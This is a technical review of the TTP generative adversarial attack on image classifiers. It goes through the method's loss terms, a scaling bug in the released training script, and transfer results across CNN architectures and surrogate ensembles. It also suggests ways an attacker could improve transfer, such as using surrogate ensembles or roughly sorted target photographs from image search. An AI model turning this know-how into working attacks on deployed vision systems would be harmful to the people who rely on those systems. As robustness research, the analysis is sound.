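The factor pⱼ makes this derivative small for any class to which the surrogate currently assigns a low probability. For the truck photograph, the derivative with respect to the wolf score is −0.211. In a model with 1,000 classes, the target's initial probability can be one in a million, which makes the derivative close to zero. At first, therefore, an altered image moves toward the target class mostly because of the cross-entropy part of the distribution-matching loss.

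KL(altered‖target) matters more once the image is close to the target, especially if the surrogate is very sure about the target images. Take an altered image with the output (0.80, 0.10, 0.10):

| Target image's output | KL(target‖altered) | KL(altered‖target) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) | 0.211 | 0.744 |
| (0.999998, 0.000001, 0.000001) | 0.223 | 2.124 |

As the target output approaches one-hot, the first column approaches −ln 0.80 = 0.223, the ordinary cross-entropy, while the second grows without limit. So when the classifier is very confident about the target images, the two-way loss pushes altered images toward near-certainty much as cross-entropy does, but penalises any probability left on other classes more heavily.

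This case may be common. The target images come from ImageNet's training set, and a supervised ImageNet surrogate was trained on the same images, so its outputs are probably more confident on them than on new ones. The paper doesn't report the surrogate's average output for the target classes, which would show how soft the labels are.

### What remains of the class boundary

On TTP's project page, Naseer and colleagues say that the method can guide the generator without "classification boundary information". This is true of the formula, which contains no class number. An attacker could in principle supply photographs of an object that isn't one of the surrogate's classes. The formula also works with a self-supervised surrogate.

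With a supervised ImageNet surrogate, however, the "features" that TTP matches are the 1,000 class scores. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) therefore describes the loss as matching a "label distribution". The training step never uses the target images' labels, but the surrogate learned its scores from labelled photographs, and the attacker selects the target images by their ImageNet class.

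Matching these scores still usually moves an altered image across the surrogate's class boundary. TTP differs from cross-entropy in how far past the boundary it pushes the image and in how it divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

That division could help an attacker. It reflects which other classes a real wolf resembles, and this may vary less between separately trained models than the exact position of a boundary does. If most models score "dog" above "truck" for images of wolves, an image with the same pattern may more often pass as a wolf on a model the attacker has never seen. This would explain better transfer without assuming that TTP avoids class boundaries, but it is a conjecture.

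The derivation also suggests a way to test it. Averaged over random pairings, the gradient of the distribution-matching loss is the same as if every altered image were compared with two fixed vectors, a and g, each containing 1,000 numbers. An attacker could compute these vectors once and then train without the 1,300 photographs. The only difference would be less random variation between batches. Replacing both comparisons with a comparison to a single one-hot label, and changing nothing else, would then show how much the information about other classes contributes.

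Naseer and colleagues ran a looser version of this comparison. They trained generators on ResNet50 and tested them on a VGG16 trained on stylised ImageNet, whose photographs are repainted in the textures of artworks. They chose this model because it is much harder to attack than an ordinary VGG16. The distribution-matching loss alone more than doubled the transfer rate of GAP and CDA. This is decent evidence that the loss helps, but it covers only one surrogate and one unseen model. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a generator trained with plain cross-entropy and TTP's smoothing and clipping came within about two points of the full TTP on three of four ordinary unseen networks.

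In the same ablation, a TTP generator trained for one epoch beat GAP and CDA generators trained for 20. Naseer and colleagues take this as a sign of rapid convergence. But an epoch of TTP takes more computation, because the generator and the surrogate also process the transformed copies of every source image.

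## 2021: augmented copies and similarities within a batch

TTP adds two terms to the distribution-matching loss. The augmentation term repeats the comparison with target images on randomly transformed copies of the source images. The neighbourhood-similarity term encourages the altered images in a batch to resemble one another about as much as target images do. The augmentation term seems to account for a good part of TTP's success on unseen models. There is much weaker evidence that the similarity term helps, and the released training script computes it in a way that almost eliminates it.

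### Transforming the image before altering it

For every batch of source images, Naseer and colleagues make a second batch by randomly applying rotation, cropping and resizing, horizontal flipping, colour jitter (small random colour changes) or conversion to greyscale. Both batches then go through the generator.

Write x̃ for the transformed copy of a source image and x̃′ for the altered version of that copy. Each copy has its own budget:

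‖x̃′ − x̃‖∞ ≤ ε

Suppose colour jitter changes a pixel value from 100 to 130. With a budget of 16, the perturbed copy can have any value from 114 to 146 at that pixel, up to 46 away from the original value. This doesn't break the attack's limit, because the copies exist only during training and the generator receives untransformed images at test time.

The augmentation term, L_aug, is the distribution-matching loss computed on the altered copies instead of the altered originals. It uses the same untransformed target images as the main loss.

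This term pushes an altered image and its altered copy to look like the target class. It doesn't compare them with each other, so any agreement between them is a by-product. Suppose the invented classifier returns (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) for wolf, dog and truck on both versions of an image. The two outputs are identical, yet each has a loss of 2.64 against the clear wolf photograph's output of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02).

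The order of operations also matters. TTP transforms the source image before perturbing it, so its generator can produce a new perturbation for each copy. *The Ultimate Combo*, a 2023 study of augmentation in iterative attacks, instead describes a framework that makes several variants of the current adversarial example at each step, so a single perturbation has to work across all of them. Suppose the target is "fire truck" and the transformation turns a source photograph on its side. TTP's generator can add upright truck patterns to the turned photograph, and the surrogate receives them upright. If the attack added the patterns first and turned the image afterwards, the patterns would also have to work sideways.

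The augmentation term in effect applies the distribution-matching loss to a larger and more varied set of source images. The target outputs are unchanged, so the loss has the same minimum.

The released script, *train.py*, makes two transformed copies of each source image instead of the formula's one. It rotates one copy, produces the other with a separate transformation routine, and computes a matching loss for each. Transformed copies therefore supply two thirds of the comparisons with target images instead of half, and every source image requires three passes through the generator.

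### Similarities within a batch

Naseer and colleagues argue that the matching losses ignore local structure, such as the relationship between an image and its transformed copies. To capture this structure, they use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

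Let tᵢ be the surrogate's raw output on target image i, before any softmax, aᵢ its output on altered image i and ãᵢ its output on the altered copy of source image i. The method fills two square tables:

Tᵢⱼ = cos(tᵢ, tⱼ)

Sᵢⱼ = cos(aᵢ, ãⱼ)

The diagonal of T is always 1 because it compares each target image with itself. The diagonal of S compares each altered image with its own altered copy and is usually lower. Naseer and colleagues make no augmented copies of the target images because those images all belong to one class, while a source batch mixes many.

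The method then applies softmax to each row of both tables. Writing T̄ and S̄ for the results, the neighbourhood-similarity term is a two-way KL divergence summed over all entries:

L_sim = Σᵢⱼ T̄ᵢⱼ log(T̄ᵢⱼ / S̄ᵢⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ S̄ᵢⱼ log(S̄ᵢⱼ / T̄ᵢⱼ)

With only two images in the batch, one row might look like this:

| | Similarities | After softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Target images | 1, 0.8 | 0.550, 0.450 |
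| Altered images | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.668, 0.332 |

The divergence is 0.030 in one direction and 0.029 in the other, so the row adds about 0.06 to the loss.

Softmax depends only on the differences within a row, so altered images with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 would match the target row exactly, although both values are lower. To reduce the loss in the example, the generator has to shrink a gap of 0.7 to 0.2. It can make the altered image more similar to the other image's copy or less similar to its own, and the gradient has the same magnitude for both changes (0.229 per unit of similarity). The second change is undesirable, but the matching losses probably prevent much of it because they pull both versions toward the same outputs.

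The target batch also has less structure to match than the word "neighbourhood" suggests. Training draws the source and target batches independently, so target images 3 and 7 have no connection to source images 3 and 7. The off-diagonal entries of T are interchangeable when averaged over many batches, so the generator can learn only a single margin from them, which is how much more similar a target image is to itself than to another image of its class.

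### A weak signal without a temperature

Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so two entries in the same row can differ by at most 2. After softmax, one can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the other. In a batch of 20, where an even split gives every entry 5%, the largest possible entry is 28%. Realistic rows will be much flatter. If a target image has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the other 19, its own entry gets 6.0% and the others get 4.9% each.

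Class scores have no such limit. When two scores differ by 10, softmax gives probabilities that differ by a factor of about 22,000, so it can put most of the probability on one class out of 1,000.

The usual fix is to divide the similarities by a small number, called a temperature, before the softmax, but TTP's formula doesn't include one. With a temperature of 0.1, the two-image row above would add 0.59 to the loss instead of 0.06.

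### What the released script computes

*train.py* computes the dot products in these tables correctly, but it then divides each table by a single number. The printed formula instead divides each dot product by the lengths of its two vectors.

The error comes from how PyTorch, the script's software library, handles one-dimensional lists. *torch.linalg.norm* returns such a list, with one length per image. The script transposes a second list of lengths and multiplies the two, apparently to get a 20 × 20 table with a product of lengths for every pair. But *torch.t* leaves a one-dimensional list unchanged, and *torch.matmul* turns two such lists into a single number, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For the target images, this number is the sum of the squared lengths in the batch.

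If all the outputs have about the same length, every entry becomes the cosine similarity divided by the batch size. In a batch of 20, similarities of 1 and 0.8 become 0.05 and 0.04, and after softmax no entry can be more than e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 times another. For a target row with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and an altered row with 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, the printed formula adds 0.018 to the loss. The script adds 0.00003, nearly 600 times less, and the gradient shrinks by a similar factor. The Adam optimiser can't correct this because it rescales the gradient of the total loss, not of each term.

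When the lengths differ, the entries also no longer measure similarity of direction. Suppose two target outputs have lengths of 10 and 20 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. The dot products in the first row are 100 and 160. The script divides both by 500, giving entries of 0.20 and 0.32, so the first image counts as more similar to the second than to itself. Scaling every output to length 1 before multiplying would fix both problems.

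The published generators may not have had the same fault. Naseer and colleagues released the training code in July 2021, a few months before they presented the paper, and its defaults differ from the paper's settings in other ways. If the published runs used this code, any gain attributed to the similarity term would need another explanation, such as ordinary variation between training runs.

### The combined loss

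The generator minimises the plain sum of the three terms:

L_G = L + L_aug + L_sim

None of the three terms, L, L_aug and L_sim, has a weight, but their relative sizes depend on the batch size. L and L_aug average over the batch, while L_sim, as printed, sums over all the rows. Doubling the batch size would roughly double the number of rows in that sum and leave the other two terms on the same scale. The script instead averages all three.

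The choice affects whether the similarity term can preserve any variety among the altered images. In the earlier example with two wolf photographs, a generator that gave every image the same output had a lower matching loss than one that reproduced the outputs of the real wolves. With the augmentation term also included, giving every image the same output lowers the loss by about 0.25.

The similarity term penalises such a generator, since identical outputs make every entry of S equal to 1. As an invented example, take a batch of 20. The penalty under the printed formula is 0.04 if different target images have a similarity of 0.8, and 0.30 if they have a similarity of 0.5. A real surrogate might give quite different values. The term could therefore restore some variety if the surrogate's outputs on the target images differ enough. In the script, however, the penalty stays below 0.0001 in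 both cases, which is too small to matter.

### Results for ten target classes

Naseer and colleagues' ablation tested transfer from ResNet50 to a VGG16 trained on stylised images. Adding the augmentation term to the matching loss and smoothing brought "a significant jump in transferability", and adding the similarity term improved it further.

The paper's appendix breaks the effect of augmentation down by target class, with a second, ordinarily trained VGG16 for comparison. Each figure is the targeted success rate on 49,950 ImageNet validation images at a budget of 16:

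| Target class | VGG16, without augmentation | VGG16, with | Stylised VGG16, without | Stylised VGG16, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Owl | 56.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Goose | 80.9% | 84.1% | 43.1% | 69.6% |
| French Bulldog | 49.0% | 63.7% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| Hippopotamus | 43.9% | 94.9% | 40.9% | 68.7% |
| Cannon | 61.9% | 79.5% | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| Fire Truck | 82.9% | 91.5% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
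| Model T | 56.5% | 76.5% | 5.8% | 20.5% |
| Parachute | 89.4% | 89.8% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Snowmobile | 41.3% | 70.4% | 6.2% | 35.4% |
| Street Sign | 72.9% | 80.8% | 19.2% | 30.9% |
| Average | 63.5% | 78.8% | 17.8% | 30.3% |

The average gain of 15 points on the ordinary VGG16 is large but very uneven across classes. Hippopotamus alone accounts for a third of the total gain, and Hippopotamus and Snowmobile together account for more than half. The nine classes other than Hippopotamus gain 11 points on average.

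Some classes gained little because they started high. Parachute was already at 89.4%. Goose gained only 3 points on the ordinary VGG16, where it started at 80.9%, but 26 on the stylised one, where it started at 43.1%. Grey Owl is an exception. It started at 56.5% and stayed there, even though it had plenty of room to rise, since a generator trained on four ResNets at once later reached 85.1%.

Naseer and colleagues write that augmentation and training on several surrogates increase the effect for every target. This is true when the two are combined, but augmentation alone slightly lowered the success rate on the stylised VGG16 for Grey Owl and Parachute.

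Each figure is based on almost 50,000 images, so the random choice of test images accounts for only a few tenths of a point. Randomness in training could matter much more. The table has only one figure per class and setting, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if a second generator were trained from a different random start.

Part of the jump to 94.9% for Hippopotamus may make up for one poor training run without augmentation. For most classes, the generator trained without augmentation did far worse on the stylised VGG16 than on the ordinary one, but for Hippopotamus the two rates were nearly equal, at 40.9% and 43.9%, so its rate on the ordinary VGG16 looks unusually low. The benefit of augmentation doesn't depend on this class, since eight of the ten classes improved on both networks.

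### Why augmentation helps

Naseer and colleagues build their explanation on Ilyas and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples contain features of the class they are meant to imitate. An unseen model may process those features differently from the surrogate and lose some of them between layers. They argue that training on transformed copies teaches the generator to use features that survive such changes.

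This is plausible, but the loss doesn't directly require it. The generator receives each copy after the transformation, so its perturbations never have to survive rotation or cropping. Instead, it has to produce target-class patterns on photographs that are already rotated, cropped or grey. This may lead it to patterns that depend less on the details of the source image, and such patterns could well transfer better, but the paper describes a different mechanism.

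A more general explanation is that augmentation reduces overfitting to the surrogate. *The Ultimate Combo* traces the idea to ordinary classifier training, where augmentation has long been used to help networks generalise. In *AIM*, Li, Ma and Jiang (2025) describe both data augmentation and TTP's similarity term as remedies for overfitting. They consider such remedies insufficient, and their generator also takes a photograph of the target class as input.

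If overfitting is the problem, augmentation should raise success on unseen models but barely raise it on the surrogate. The per-class table has no figures for the surrogate, so it can't confirm this.

It also can't separate the effect of the copies' variety from the effect of their number. Over 20 epochs, a generator learns from a million altered images without augmentation and two million with one added copy of each source image. Training without augmentation for 40 epochs would show whether the extra images matter by themselves, as would replacing the source images with transformed copies instead of adding copies.

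The similarity term's formula needs the altered copies, so a generator trained without augmentation can't use it as printed. Naseer and colleagues don't say whether they dropped the term for those generators or used unaltered copies in it. If they dropped it, the 15 points measure the effect of augmentation and the similarity term together. The ablation avoids this problem by adding the similarity term last, but it never tests the term without augmentation, and it covers only one surrogate and one unseen model.

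The most useful test missing from the comparison with GAP and CDA is to train a cross-entropy generator with the same transformed copies, which is possible because augmentation doesn't depend on distribution matching. If GAP gained as much from the copies as TTP did, a good part of TTP's lead over GAP would come from them rather than from matching the target class.

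## 2021: transfer to unseen architectures

Naseer and colleagues tested TTP on classifiers that were not used to train its generators. At a budget of 16, TTP reached the target class more often than GAP and CDA on every classifier, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the surrogate. TTP more than tripled CDA's average rate when the surrogate was VGG19, and beat it by ten points when the surrogate was ResNet50, where CDA already averaged near 70%.

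All the networks in these tests are convolutional, which means they pass small learned filters across the picture, and all had ordinary ImageNet training. They differ in how their layers connect. A VGG network is a plain sequence of layers. A ResNet adds skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block's layers. A DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in its block. The number in a name is the number of layers. WideResNet-50-2, or WideResNet for short, is a ResNet50 with more channels in its inner layers.

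### Three test designs

For their main test, Naseer and colleagues took ten target classes, including Grey Owl and Street Sign, from Inkawhich and colleagues' work on feature distributions. Each generator altered the 49,950 ImageNet validation images that don't show its target, and the published rate is the average over the ten targets.

A smaller test keeps the ten targets but, for each one, alters only 450 images from the other nine target classes. It allows a comparison with Inkawhich and colleagues' iterative attacks, the strongest of which uses several layers of the surrogate together with its final output. From DenseNet121 to ResNet50, that attack reached 48.3%, compared with 53.73% for CDA and 69.60% for TTP. TTP's rates were only 0.9 to 2.9 points lower in the main test, which Naseer and colleagues call more challenging.

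The 100-target test checks whether the ten original target classes are representative. Naseer and colleagues divided ImageNet's classes into 100 sets of ten and say they drew one class at random from each. The draw can't have been entirely random, because the list of 100 contains all ten original targets, which would happen by chance about once in ten billion draws. They probably kept those ten and drew the other 90. They used only ResNet50 as the surrogate for this test.

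### Success rates at a budget of 16

The table gives targeted success rates, in per cent, for the main test. Po-TRIP, a 2020 attack, was the most successful iterative method in this comparison. The last column shows TTP trained on four networks from the surrogate's family at once.

| Surrogate | Unseen model | Po-TRIP | GAP | CDA | TTP | TTP, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | DenseNet121 | 4.61 | 16.19 | 16.26 | 45.77 | 71.41 |
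| VGG19 | ResNet50 | 3.21 | 15.83 | 16.22 | 45.87 | 71.68 |
| VGG19 | ResNet152 | 1.78 | 5.89 | 5.73 | 27.18 | 50.78 |
| VGG19 | WideResNet | 2.01 | 7.78 | 8.35 | 32.63 | 48.03 |
| DenseNet121 | VGG19 | 8.10 | 39.01 | 42.77 | 58.90 | 76.96 |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | 11.21 | 47.85 | 54.28 | 68.72 | 88.81 |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | 7.83 | 39.25 | 44.11 | 57.11 | 83.48 |
| DenseNet121 | WideResNet | 8.50 | 34.79 | 46.01 | 56.80 | 81.85 |
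| ResNet50 | VGG19 | 12.01 | 58.47 | 64.58 | 78.15 | 90.43 |
| ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | 19.43 | 71.72 | 73.57 | 81.64 | 94.39 |
| ResNet50 | ResNet152 | 14.41 | 64.89 | 70.30 | 80.56 | – |
| ResNet50 | WideResNet | 15.10 | 61.82 | 69.27 | 78.25 | 92.63 |

One cell is empty because ResNet152 is one of the four surrogate ResNets. GAP, CDA and TTP all succeeded on 96% to 99% of images on their own surrogates, so the differences in the table come from how well the attacks transfer.

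The paper's abstract cites the pair VGG19 and WideResNet, where TTP's 32.63% is almost four times CDA's 8.35%. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, TTP's 81.64% is only 1.1 times CDA's 73.57%. Averages over the four unseen models show how much the surrogate matters:

| Surrogate | CDA | TTP | Gain in points | Share of CDA's failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 11.6% | 37.9% | 26.2 | 30% |
| DenseNet121 | 46.8% | 60.4% | 13.6 | 26% |
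| ResNet50 | 69.4% | 79.7% | 10.2 | 33% |
| ResNet50, 100 targets | 55.7% | 74.3% | 18.7 | 42% |

Part of the dependence on the surrogate is a ceiling effect. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, CDA fails on only 31% of images, so no method could beat it by more than 31 points. The last column divides TTP's gain by CDA's failure rate, and the three surrogates differ much less on this measure. An attacker who has only a VGG network will still care more about the increase from 12% to 38% than about this ratio. But the table is only weak evidence that matching the target class works especially well with poor surrogates.

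The ten original targets were fairly easy, particularly for CDA. Going from 10 targets to 100 lowered CDA's average by 14 points and TTP's by 5. If Naseer and colleagues used the same generators for the shared ten, the other 90 targets average about 54% for CDA and 74% for TTP. Success rates still vary a lot between classes. On DenseNet121, TTP's ResNet50 generator for Lipstick succeeded on 95.20% of images and the one for Rapeseed on 49.59%.

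It's less clear how much of the lead comes from TTP's loss. Anqi Zhao and colleagues trained a cross-entropy generator on ResNet50 with TTP's smoothing and clipping, and it averaged 77.6% on the same four unseen models. That is eight points above CDA and two below TTP, so smoothing and other training details could account for most of TTP's ten-point gain over CDA in the ResNet50 row. Their comparison doesn't cover VGG19, where TTP's lead was largest, or the 100 targets.

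The iterative attacks were weak baselines because Naseer and colleagues ran them with default settings, which at the time usually meant too few steps. When Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues attacked ResNet50 with their raw-score loss and randomly assigned targets, success on DenseNet121 rose from 29.3% after 20 steps to 72.5% after 300. On TTP's ten targets, the longer attack reached 75.9%, compared with 79.6% for TTP. With four ResNets as surrogates, it reached 99.4%, compared with 92.9% for TTP. Naseer and colleagues' claim that generators are "far superior" therefore holds only against attacks run for too few steps, with a possible exception for VGG surrogates. After 300 steps on VGG16, the iterative attack reached 11.2% on ResNet50 and 13.2% on DenseNet121, far below TTP's 46% from VGG19, although the targets and the VGG networks differed.

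### Training on four surrogates at once

Naseer and colleagues also trained generators on four VGGs (11, 13, 16 and 19 layers), four DenseNets (121, 161, 169 and 201) and four ResNets (18, 50, 101 and 152) to test whether several weak models of one family could together represent the target class well.

Ensembles of surrogates from one family transferred much better than single surrogates. Replacing VGG19 with four VGGs raised the average on the unseen models from 37.9% to 60.5%, and replacing DenseNet121 with four DenseNets raised it from 60.4% to 82.8%. For the ResNets, the average over the three models outside the ensemble rose from 79.3% to 92.5%. With DenseNet and ResNet surrogates, adding three networks helped more than switching from CDA to TTP.

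Even together, the four VGGs reached 48.03% on WideResNet, less than a single model from another family, whether DenseNet121 (56.80%) or ResNet50 (78.25%).

The benefit also depends on the target. On VGG16, using four ResNet surrogates instead of one raised the average over the ten targets from 78.8% to 89.1%. Snowmobile rose from 70.4% to 89.6%, but French Bulldog barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.3%.

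The published comparison has no GAP or CDA generator trained on the same ensembles. Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that iterative cross-entropy attacks transfer better when they use several surrogates, so a cross-entropy generator would probably improve too. The ensemble results therefore show how well an attacker can do with TTP, but give little evidence about whether matching the target class's feature distribution makes better use of several surrogates than cross-entropy does.

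### Similar networks and good surrogates

Naseer and colleagues found that, within a model family, targeted transfer falls as the size difference between the surrogate and the unseen model grows. Besides the drop from ResNet152 to ResNet18 mentioned earlier, they found that a generator trained on ResNet18 transfers poorly to ResNet152.

On the project page, Naseer and colleagues say that untargeted attacks behave like targeted ones when transferred from small models to large ones, but not from large to small. This makes sense because a weak model makes mistakes easily but is no more likely than a strong one to respond to a particular pattern as the attacker wants.

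They extend the idea to pairs from different families. ResNet50 and DenseNet121 transfer better to each other than to VGG19, which they attribute to the skip connections that both have and VGG19 lacks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* later retested the released ResNet50 generators, and its results are consistent with this. The generators reached 79.5% on DenseNet121 but only 39.8% on Inception-v3, which runs filters of several sizes side by side.

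Similarity to ResNet50 can't fully explain these results. ResNet152 and WideResNet are its closest relatives in the main test, but DenseNet121 was the easiest unseen model to attack for GAP, CDA and TTP. TTP scored only one point higher on DenseNet121 than on ResNet152 when trained on photographs, but more than eight points higher when Naseer and colleagues trained it on paintings (84.76% versus 76.27%).

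The transfer rate also depends on which of two networks is the surrogate, even though the difference between them is the same in both directions. TTP reached 78.15% from ResNet50 to VGG19 but 45.87% from VGG19 to ResNet50. Some networks are better surrogates than others. Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues found the same ranking with iterative attacks. ResNet50 and DenseNet121 were better surrogates than VGG16 and Inception-v3, and they suggest that skip connections may be the reason. Similarity seems more useful for predicting which unseen models will resist attacks from a given surrogate than for choosing the surrogate.

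The same problem affects a finding about batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread. Naseer and colleagues tested generators trained on DenseNets and ResNets against VGG networks with and without this step. They found that the attacks transferred better to the versions with it, and suggest that batch normalisation makes a model more vulnerable.

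But standard DenseNets and ResNets also use batch normalisation. A VGG with batch normalisation is therefore more like the surrogate, so the paper's finding about similarity would predict the same result. Testing surrogates without batch normalisation would distinguish the two explanations. If similarity explains the result, generators trained on those surrogates should do better on the VGGs that also lack it.

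Other figures in the paper are mixed. All eight iterative attacks computed on ResNet50 in the appendix did better on VGG19 with batch normalisation than on a VGG16 listed without it. The strongest reached 32.1% on VGG19 and 19.0% on VGG16. TTP's ResNet50 generators did about equally well on both, at 78.2% and 78.8%. Since VGG16 and VGG19 also differ in depth, neither comparison isolates the effect of batch normalisation.

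### What pattern transfers

If TTP works as Naseer and colleagues describe, its generators should draw things that many networks associate with the target class. The generators' outputs before they are clipped to the perturbation budget give some idea of what they draw. For the target class Snowmobile, the generator trained on DenseNet121 drew mainly the snowmobile's blades, while the one trained on DenseNet169 drew the pine trees that often appear behind snowmobiles in photographs.

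These two networks are from the same family and were trained on the same photographs, but they apparently rely on different evidence for the class. Naseer and colleagues use this example to explain why ensembles help. A generator trained on both networks has to work against both, so it should draw more of what makes a snowmobile photograph recognisable. The example also shows that "features of the target class" can include the background. However, it is only one pair of generators judged by eye, and clipping to 16 may remove much of what appears in the raw output.

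Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues also found target-class patterns in iterative attacks once they removed the limit on the perturbation, but they consider TTP's clearer. They argue that targeted transfer depends on patterns that people can also recognise, while untargeted attacks can succeed with patterns that people can't. If so, TTP should do worse when the budget is too small for such patterns. When the budget was cut to 8, its success rate from ResNet50 to DenseNet121 fell from 79.6% to 37.5%, below the longer iterative attack's 44.5%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* found a similar fall, from 79.5% to 38.6%, but it used released generators that had not been retrained for the smaller budget, which may account for part of the fall.

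In 2023, Anqi Zhao and colleagues tested the perturbations without the photographs. They scaled them up and fed them directly to classifiers. The table sets their results for TTP beside the rates for complete altered images in the smaller ten-target test:

| Surrogate | Unseen model | Perturbation alone | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | DenseNet121 | 9.36% | 48.29% |
| VGG19 | ResNet50 | 10.58% | 47.07% |
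| DenseNet121 | VGG19 | 19.44% | 61.75% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | 16.20% | 69.60% |
| ResNet50 | VGG19 | 25.02% | 79.04% |
| ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | 33.96% | 84.42% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would choose the target 0.1% of the time, so even 9.36% is strong evidence that the perturbations contain something other networks associate with the target class. But the perturbations alone succeed only about a fifth to two fifths as often as the altered images. Either the photograph contributes to the attack or classifiers perform poorly on such unnatural inputs.

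The results on the surrogates may help explain why VGG19 is a poor one. VGG19 assigned 75.11% of the perturbations made on it to the target class, while ResNet50 did so for only 40.69% of its own. VGG19 seems to respond to patterns that have little effect on other networks, so training on it doesn't push a generator toward patterns that transfer better. This is a guess from three surrogates, but it fits the transfer rates.

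Naseer and colleagues also say that TTP adapts its pattern to each input "to achieve maximum transferability", and show examples for targets such as Lipstick and Buckle. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) observed nearly the opposite in two other generators, LTP and BIA, which produced almost the same circular texture whatever the input. They also found that LTP's perturbations left 424 of the 512 channels in the attacked layer of the VGG16 surrogate largely unaffected.

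That observation doesn't carry over directly to TTP. LTP and BIA are untargeted and learn to push the features in one middle layer away from their original values, so a single disruptive texture may be enough. TTP has to push images into a particular class. Its matching loss favours giving every altered image the same class scores, but different pixel patterns can produce those scores.

Clipping makes the perturbation depend on the source image, so differences between perturbations don't prove adaptation either. Suppose a generator returned the value 130 at some position for every photograph. Where the source value is 100, the clipped change is +16, and where it is 200, the change is −16. Even a generator that ignored its input would produce a different perturbation for each photograph, containing a faint negative of it. These traces could also have caused errors in the classifiers that received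 the perturbations alone. The generator's raw outputs, before clipping, are better evidence. Naseer and colleagues show some, but a few pictures can't establish that the variation improves transfer.

A fixed pattern can work fairly well without being adapted to each photograph. Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues computed one pattern per class from a plain grey image and added each pattern to 1,000 photographs. When they tested the patterns on the same network used to compute them, the network predicted the target class for 65.9% of photographs with VGG16 and 22.8% with ResNet50, averaged over all 1,000 classes. Adaptation may therefore matter more with a ResNet surrogate than with a VGG. A direct test would be to add the perturbation that TTP made for one photograph to a different one. If the success rate on unseen models barely fell, the generator's perturbations would have much the same effect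 as a single fixed pattern, even if they looked different.

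## 2021: which labels the method needs

Naseer and colleagues describe TTP as "independent of the source or target domain labels" and say that it can remove the cost of labelled data. This combines the claims that source images need no labels, that target images need none, and that the surrogate can be a model trained without any. The claim about source images is correct, but it is also true of GAP and CDA. Target images do need sorting, though probably only roughly. The claim about the surrogate is new, and it rests on one experiment with a self-supervised model.

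### Source images

TTP's loss uses only the surrogate's output on the altered source image, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the original shows. The same is true of GAP and CDA. Some later generators need more information; M3D (2023), for example, needs labelled source images.

Naseer and colleagues went further and trained generators on paintings, which look quite unlike the ImageNet photographs in the test. The surrogates and target classes stayed the same. The table gives targeted success rates at a budget of 16, averaged over the ten usual targets:

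| Surrogate | Unseen model | Trained on paintings | Trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | VGG19 | 57.91% | 58.90% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | 71.35% | 68.72% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | 55.57% | 57.11% |
| DenseNet121 | WideResNet | 53.45% | 56.80% |
| ResNet50 | VGG19 | 73.09% | 78.15% |
| ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | 84.76% | 81.64% |
| ResNet50 | ResNet152 | 76.27% | 80.56% |
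| ResNet50 | WideResNet | 75.92% | 78.25% |

Training on paintings instead of photographs lowered TTP's average by about one point with DenseNet121 as the surrogate and two with ResNet50. TTP trained on paintings still beat CDA's published averages by 13 and 8 points, respectively. Paintings did better than photographs in two of the eight rows, but differences of this size could come from randomness in training.

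The source images therefore matter little, at least when the rest of the training setup comes from ImageNet. In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) call this setup data leakage, because TTP computes its loss with a classifier trained on the same dataset as the unseen model and takes its target images from that dataset too. The criticism is fair if the paintings result is meant to show that an attacker doesn't need the unseen model's training data. But they overstate it when they write that TTP uses all the images of that dataset, since each generator needs target photographs from only one class.

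### Target images

Naseer and colleagues say they use the 1,300 target images "without their original labels". The training step uses no labels, but someone had to decide that each image shows the target class, for example a fire truck. Putting the images in one folder gives the method the same information as labeling each one "fire truck".

Naseer and colleagues criticise *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* for needing a labelled dataset to train its small networks. TTP needs only photographs of the target class. However, the other photographs used to train those networks need almost no labelling, because about 999 of every 1,000 random ImageNet photographs don't show the target. The difference between TTP and some earlier attacks is therefore smaller than the criticism suggests.

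A rough collection of target photographs would probably be good enough for TTP. Suppose 10% of the photographs in a "wolf" folder show trucks, and the invented classifier from earlier returns (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for each wolf and (0.042, 0.114, 0.844) for each truck. The wolf probability is then 0.81 in the arithmetic mean of the outputs and 0.86 in the geometric mean. The matching loss pulls altered images toward a compromise between these two means, so the mistakes barely change what the generator learns. Image search results might therefore be accurate enough. The attacker might also need far fewer than 1,300 photographs, because their number affects only how accurately they represent the two means. Naseer and colleagues didn't vary the number or quality of the target images, so this is a prediction from the formula.

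With a supervised surrogate, the attacker could start with unsorted photographs and keep those that the surrogate assigns to the target class. This would require no new labels, but the attack would then depend on the labels used to train the surrogate.

### A surrogate trained without labels

Unlike GAP and CDA, TTP can use a self-supervised surrogate, because its loss only compares two vectors. Naseer and colleagues tested this with MoCo, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to two random crops of the same photograph and dissimilar embeddings to crops of different photographs. They then attacked ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 16.

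"On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations" reports that TTP trained through MoCo transferred better than GAP and CDA trained through a labelled classifier. MoCo has no class boundaries, so this is the paper's best evidence that TTP doesn't need them. The result also counts against the suspicion that TTP is merely cross-entropy with a softer label, since MoCo has no target-class output for a generator to raise.

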